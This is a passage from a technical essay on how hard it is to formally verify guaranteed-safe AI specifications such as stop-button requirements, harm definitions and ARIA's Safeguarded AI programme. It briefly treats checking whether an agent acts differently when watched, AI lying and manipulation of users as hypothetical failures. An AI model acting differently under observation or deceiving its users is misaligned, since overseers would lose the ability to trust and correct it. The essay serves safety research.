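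The failures are harder to interpret. EasyProver neither proved nor refuted that a 66-line merge-sort program always finishes successfully. Merge sort is a standard algorithm with well-understood proofs, so EasyProver more likely failed because of the time limit than because no short proof exists. But the failed search alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is usually very difficult to show that a particular statement has no short proof.

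AEGIS also leaves out requirements like S4, the kind with the worst bounds. S4 concerns systems that run indefinitely and can respond to the same inputs in several ways, whereas each AEGIS program is a single function without outside interaction, so each input has only one execution. Success on AEGIS therefore supports using AI provers for invariants, termination and comparisons like S3, but is only indirect evidence that they could find the strategies and prophecies that S4 may need.

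## What do the bounds imply for guaranteed-safe AI proposals?

The definition of guaranteed safe AI barely limits how much computation verification can require. Dalrymple and colleagues define a safety specification as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of a policy and a world model. S1 to S5 all fit this definition, with 1 for "holds" and 0 for "fails", and so do undecidable requirements. How much the verifier has to compute therefore depends on what developers specify, how they build the world model and what kind of guarantee they accept.

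### The framework's choices and their costs

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one specification language. It replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with bounds on probabilities. It can require, for example, that after any press of stop the agent eventually halts with probability at least 0.99. Checking this takes polynomial time on an explicit model. They also mention causal counterfactual queries "or even hyperproperties". A counterfactual query needs a second copy of the model, in which the agent acts differently. The complexity of checking hyperproperties can grow as a tower of exponentials, but only if their quantifiers alternate.

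Their proposed definition of harm shows how much can depend on a detail of the model. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an agent switches off a backup, a disk fails and the data are lost. If the agent had left the backup on, the same disk failure would have done no damage.

In their causal models, equations determine the outcome once the background conditions are fixed. Checking "the agent never causes harm" then means comparing pairs of runs with the same background conditions and different actions, so the property has the form ∀∀ and self-composition can check it. But if the alternative action could have had several outcomes, "would have led to" is ambiguous. If it means that every outcome of the alternative would have been better, then showing that a bad run involved no harm requires finding,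 for each alternative action, a run that is no better. The property then has the form ∀∃, like S4. Developers can avoid the quantifier alternation by treating everything that chance or other people decide as a background condition.

Under the framework, the world model should also overapproximate all relevant effects where feasible, which is sound for "for all" requirements but not for claims that something is possible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, by allowing a set of behaviours for each person and checking safety for all of them. This works for bystanders, but not for the operator in S5. If the verifier checks every behaviour, it must include an operator who never presses stop. If it instead looks for some behaviour that leads to a halt, an overapproximate model may include options that the real operator lacks. For S5, the model should therefore underapproximate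 the operator's options and overapproximate everyone else's.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers in eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) to a proof that people can read and check (level 10), and count levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 9 includes any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, so a strong guarantee can allow some failures. Allowing them doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. If the model contains choices as well as chance, computing the exact probability that an LTL requirement holds is harder than checking that it always holds.

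Simulation can take much less computation if chance alone determines each step. About 26,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many states the model has. Bounding very small probabilities takes many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a billion, a verifier needs about three billion runs without a failure.

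However, a conservative model leaves many choices open, and a simulator would have to find the worst way of making them. Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1985 that problems of this kind, in which choices alternate with random events, are PSPACE-complete even over a fairly short horizon. Conservative modelling can therefore remove the main computational advantage of a probabilistic guarantee.

Developers can also deploy the AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. With a time limit, bounded model checking can settle S1, and the complexity of checking formulas with many quantifier alternations no longer grows as a tower of exponentials. But the system must still be able to reach the safe mode when time runs out, which is a requirement like S5. The verifier must also rule out harm that begins before the deadline and appears afterwards.

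### Sorting the proposed specifications

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that runs only software with a machine-checked proof of compliance. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme with related aims, called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within verified limits. The table classifies specifications from these proposals and from the 2024 framework. Its last column counts alternations of trace quantifiers.

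| Specification | Source | Kind | Alternations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains access without valid credentials | Tegmark and Omohundro | invariant, with a bit that records the check | 0 |
| AI hardware works only in one area, or until an expiry date | Tegmark and Omohundro | invariant | 0 |
| Chips stop soon after their supply of digital tokens stops | Tegmark and Omohundro | trace property | 0 |
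| A system reveals only permitted information | Tegmark and Omohundro | comparison | 0 if deterministic, otherwise often 1 |
| An agent has only the access its purpose requires | Tegmark and Omohundro | ability | 0 |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes certain pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues | invariant | 0 |
| A self-driving car follows traffic rules | Dalrymple and colleagues | invariants and trace properties | 0 |
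| A backup system can always bring the car to a safe state | Dalrymple and colleagues | ability | 0 |
| A data centre isolates its customers from each other | Dalrymple and colleagues | comparison | 0 if deterministic, otherwise often 1 |
| A translated program does what the original does | Dalrymple and colleagues | comparison | 0 if the original is deterministic, otherwise 1 |
| The AI rarely injures anyone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing | Dalrymple | comparison of probabilities | 0 |

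None of these needs more than one alternation, so the bounds with taller towers of exponentials don't apply. They need one only when a system may respond to the same inputs in several ways. For example, a translated program should do only what the original could have done, so each of its runs needs a matching run of the original.

Least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the permissions it needs, is harder to verify than a fixed list of permissions. Staying within the list is an invariant, but to prove least privilege, a verifier must also show for each permission on the list that the agent has no strategy for doing its job without it. Tegmark and Omohundro leave open whether the rule can be formally specified.

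The token scheme suggests a way to reduce the computation needed to verify other ability requirements. Whoever issues the tokens always has the same simple strategy, which is to stop issuing them, so the verifier only has to check that the chips then stop in time. In the stop-button example, S2 implies S5 if the operator can press stop in every reachable state. The operator also doesn't need to know what the agent is doing, so the verifier avoids the heavy computation of verifying ability under partial observation.

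Tegmark and Omohundro also want to guarantee that an AI never lies. If each state had labels for what the AI asserts and what it believes, "it never asserts what it disbelieves" would be an invariant. Obtaining the labels is the hard part, because developers have no reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

### What ARIA has asked for and funded

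ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for theory projects, stated that the programme was "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". Short descriptions are easier for people to audit, but they put the programme's models in the compact category, where even checking an invariant is PSPACE-complete.

The statements ARIA wanted to certify are more modest. They are linear inequalities between the probabilities of conditions at different times, joined by "and" and "or", and they must hold for all values of some variables, such as the initial conditions. Such statements can still usefully compare how an agent acts when watched and unwatched. Suppose a fair coin flip determines at the start whether anybody will watch the agent. Let p be the probability that the agent is watched and acts at step 20, and q the probability that it is unwatched and acts at step 20. If p and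 q differ by at most 0.005, being watched changes the agent's probability of acting at that step by at most one percentage point. In an explicit model without choices, a verifier can compute both probabilities by following each transition at most 20 times, and it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

ARIA's list of desired model types is much broader and includes stochastic hybrid systems and models in which several agents each see only part of the state. Many basic questions about these models are undecidable. For models with several agents, though, undecidability mainly affects the search for good strategies. If the model is finite and each agent has a fixed controller with finite memory, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, and verification is much easier.

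In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand and put more effort into its verification toolkit. It did so because Dalrymple, then programme director, expected frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that communicates over the internet. "No message passes unless a rule allows it" is an invariant, while keeping messages secret is a hyperproperty because it involves comparing executions. Dalrymple did not mention computational complexity as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence that the bounds had become an obstacle.

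*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (Ammann, May 2026), makes cybersecurity the initial focus. The specifications are still probabilistic temporal-logic statements and counterfactual queries, such as a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann acknowledges that exact proofs may be intractable for a neural network controlling a power grid, or for a complex concurrent program under every possible order of execution. Ammann proposes training certificates instead, including some that are themselves neural networks.

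ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, many of them on modelling languages. None of the titles mentions hyperproperties. One project develops supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next, and it can be used as a probabilistic counterpart of an inductive invariant.

For example, suppose a stop channel's error count starts at 2. At each step it falls by one with probability 0.9 or rises by one with probability 0.1. At 0 a technician repairs the channel permanently, and at 6 it fails. Give an error count of x the value 9ˣ⁻⁶. Until the count reaches 0 or 6, the expected value after the next step equals the current value, because 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. The value starts at 9⁻⁴ and is 1 when the channel fails, so the probability of failure is at most 9⁻⁴, or one in 6,561. This value function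 is the certificate, and a checker can confirm it one transition at a time. But if the certificate is a neural network, the checker has to prove an inequality about that network for every state, which is NP-hard in general.

Some of the applications on Ammann's list do need an alternation. One is lock-free data structures, which several processors can use at once without waiting for each other. The usual correctness condition requires every concurrent execution to have the same result as some sequential one. Engineers often prove this by identifying the step at which each operation takes effect, then using those steps to build the matching sequential execution.

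The operating-system kernel seL4 is a larger example. Its developers proved that every behaviour of the code matches one that an abstract specification allows, which is again a ∀∃ statement. They worked out the matching steps themselves, and in 2009 they reported a total effort of about 20 person-years for a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. So one alternation need not prevent verification when people design the system for it and supply the strategy.

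*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies only conditions on the actions an agent can take through a fixed interface, and leaves out properties such as truthfulness and non-deception.

### The disagreement about feasibility

Doubts about the computation needed for safety proofs are older than the guaranteed-safe AI framework. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anybody could prove in advance that an artificial general intelligence would stay close to its initial goals, except for a fictitious design that used "infeasibly much computational resources". The complexity bounds don't establish that Goertzel was right, because they concern the hardest systems of each size, and developers don't have to build those.

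Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving, but argues that the main difficulty is modeling the most serious threats, which nobody can do precisely enough. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful, for example, would require simulating it inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Verification would be even harder, because a proof has to cover every possible starting condition, not just the one that a simulation covers.

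A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain listed pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a list takes very little computation and no model of the body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give the broader example of an AI that rejects any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. Dickson's objection applies to this broader version, which the commenter's reply doesn't address.

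Restricting the specification in this way reduces the computation needed for verification. Most of the narrow examples in the table are invariants or trace properties, for which IC3, SAT solvers and AI provers already work well on many systems. Success still depends on designing systems that have short proofs. Narrow specifications also don't rule out every harm, since a chatbot that stays inside its permitted area and runs on certified chips can still manipulate its users.

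Abstraction, another common reply, makes the model smaller by leaving out detail. Critics doubt that an abstraction of people can be both sound and useful. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, one critic asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The simplest one allows for any behaviour after a person reads a message. That model is sound and takes little computation to check, but it can't be used to prove a message harmless if the reader can cause harm. A more precise model would need evidence about what people will not do, and better algorithms can't supply that.

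Proponents also hope to verify components separately and combine the results, which avoids searching through combinations of the components' states. But each check needs assumptions about the other components, and finding assumptions that are both short and sufficient can be as hard as finding an inductive invariant. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore point to research on inferring such assumptions automatically.

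Composition works less well for ∀∃ requirements. Suppose an agent satisfies S4 on its own, because its model allows a stop signal at any time and the agent always obeys. If engineers connect it to a console that never sends the signal, the combined system violates S4, because the partner trace existed only while the signal was a free input. Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that two systems that satisfy generalised noninterference can similarly violate it when connected.

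Tegmark and Omohundro rely most heavily on AI to do the work. They describe proving as a search through exponentially many strings and note that splitting a proof into two halves can reduce the search from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 50, that cuts the number of candidates from about 10³⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Splitting helps only if a suitable halfway statement exists and the AI can find it, and it doesn't shorten the proof.

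They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct for a finite system, because listing every reachable state is a proof. But such a list could be too long to store, so failing to find a proof is only weak evidence about whether the system is safe.

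The argument fails for world models with continuous quantities. If a single sound proof system could prove the safety of every safe hybrid automaton, a program could search for a proof and for a path to a bad state at the same time. One search would always succeed, so reachability would be decidable, which it isn't. So for any sound proof system, there are safe hybrid automata whose safety it can't prove, though a developer may be able to avoid building them.

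Verification at run time can avoid some of the work. Dalrymple's first thesis suggests it for systems where checking every case in advance would take exponential computation. A fast verifier checks only what could soon happen from the current state, and a backup controller takes over if the check fails. This works well for invariants and deadlines, but less well for comparisons between runs, which also depend on what the agent could have done in other runs. It protects people only if the backup controller can still prevent the harm.

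### Objections that faster verification would not answer

Most of Dickson's objections would remain even if a computer could settle every verification question instantly. A proof would still be about a model of the world, and somebody would still have to measure the initial conditions. Dickson illustrates the difficulty of measurement with a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took researchers years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. Users would also need evidence that their machine is the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-detecting hardware with its own proofs for this purpose, but Dickson expects this hardware to need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

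Dickson also reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow some probability of harm, so the guarantee can be a limit on risk. This correction is fair, and allowing some risk lets the model represent known uncertainty. But the limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how quickly model errors can accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% after 1,000 steps. After a year at one step per second, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the proof guarantees almost nothing about the year as a whole. Limiting deployment time may therefore matter more for limiting accumulated model error than for reducing computation.

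They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs good predictions for only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might do. Similarly, verification tools can find violations in much larger systems than they can prove correct.

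Another commenter on the defence of the framework supports run-time monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. A guarantee and monitoring can be compatible, because the proof shows what follows from the model and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The criticism is stronger as an objection to the word "guarantee". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but says that many papers substantially overclaim.

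Even a perfect world model doesn't ensure that the specification is right. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may track real harm in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a capable AI optimises against the proxy. A more accurate definition of harm would probably be longer, but for a large world model the bounds give more reason to avoid quantifier alternations than to avoid length.
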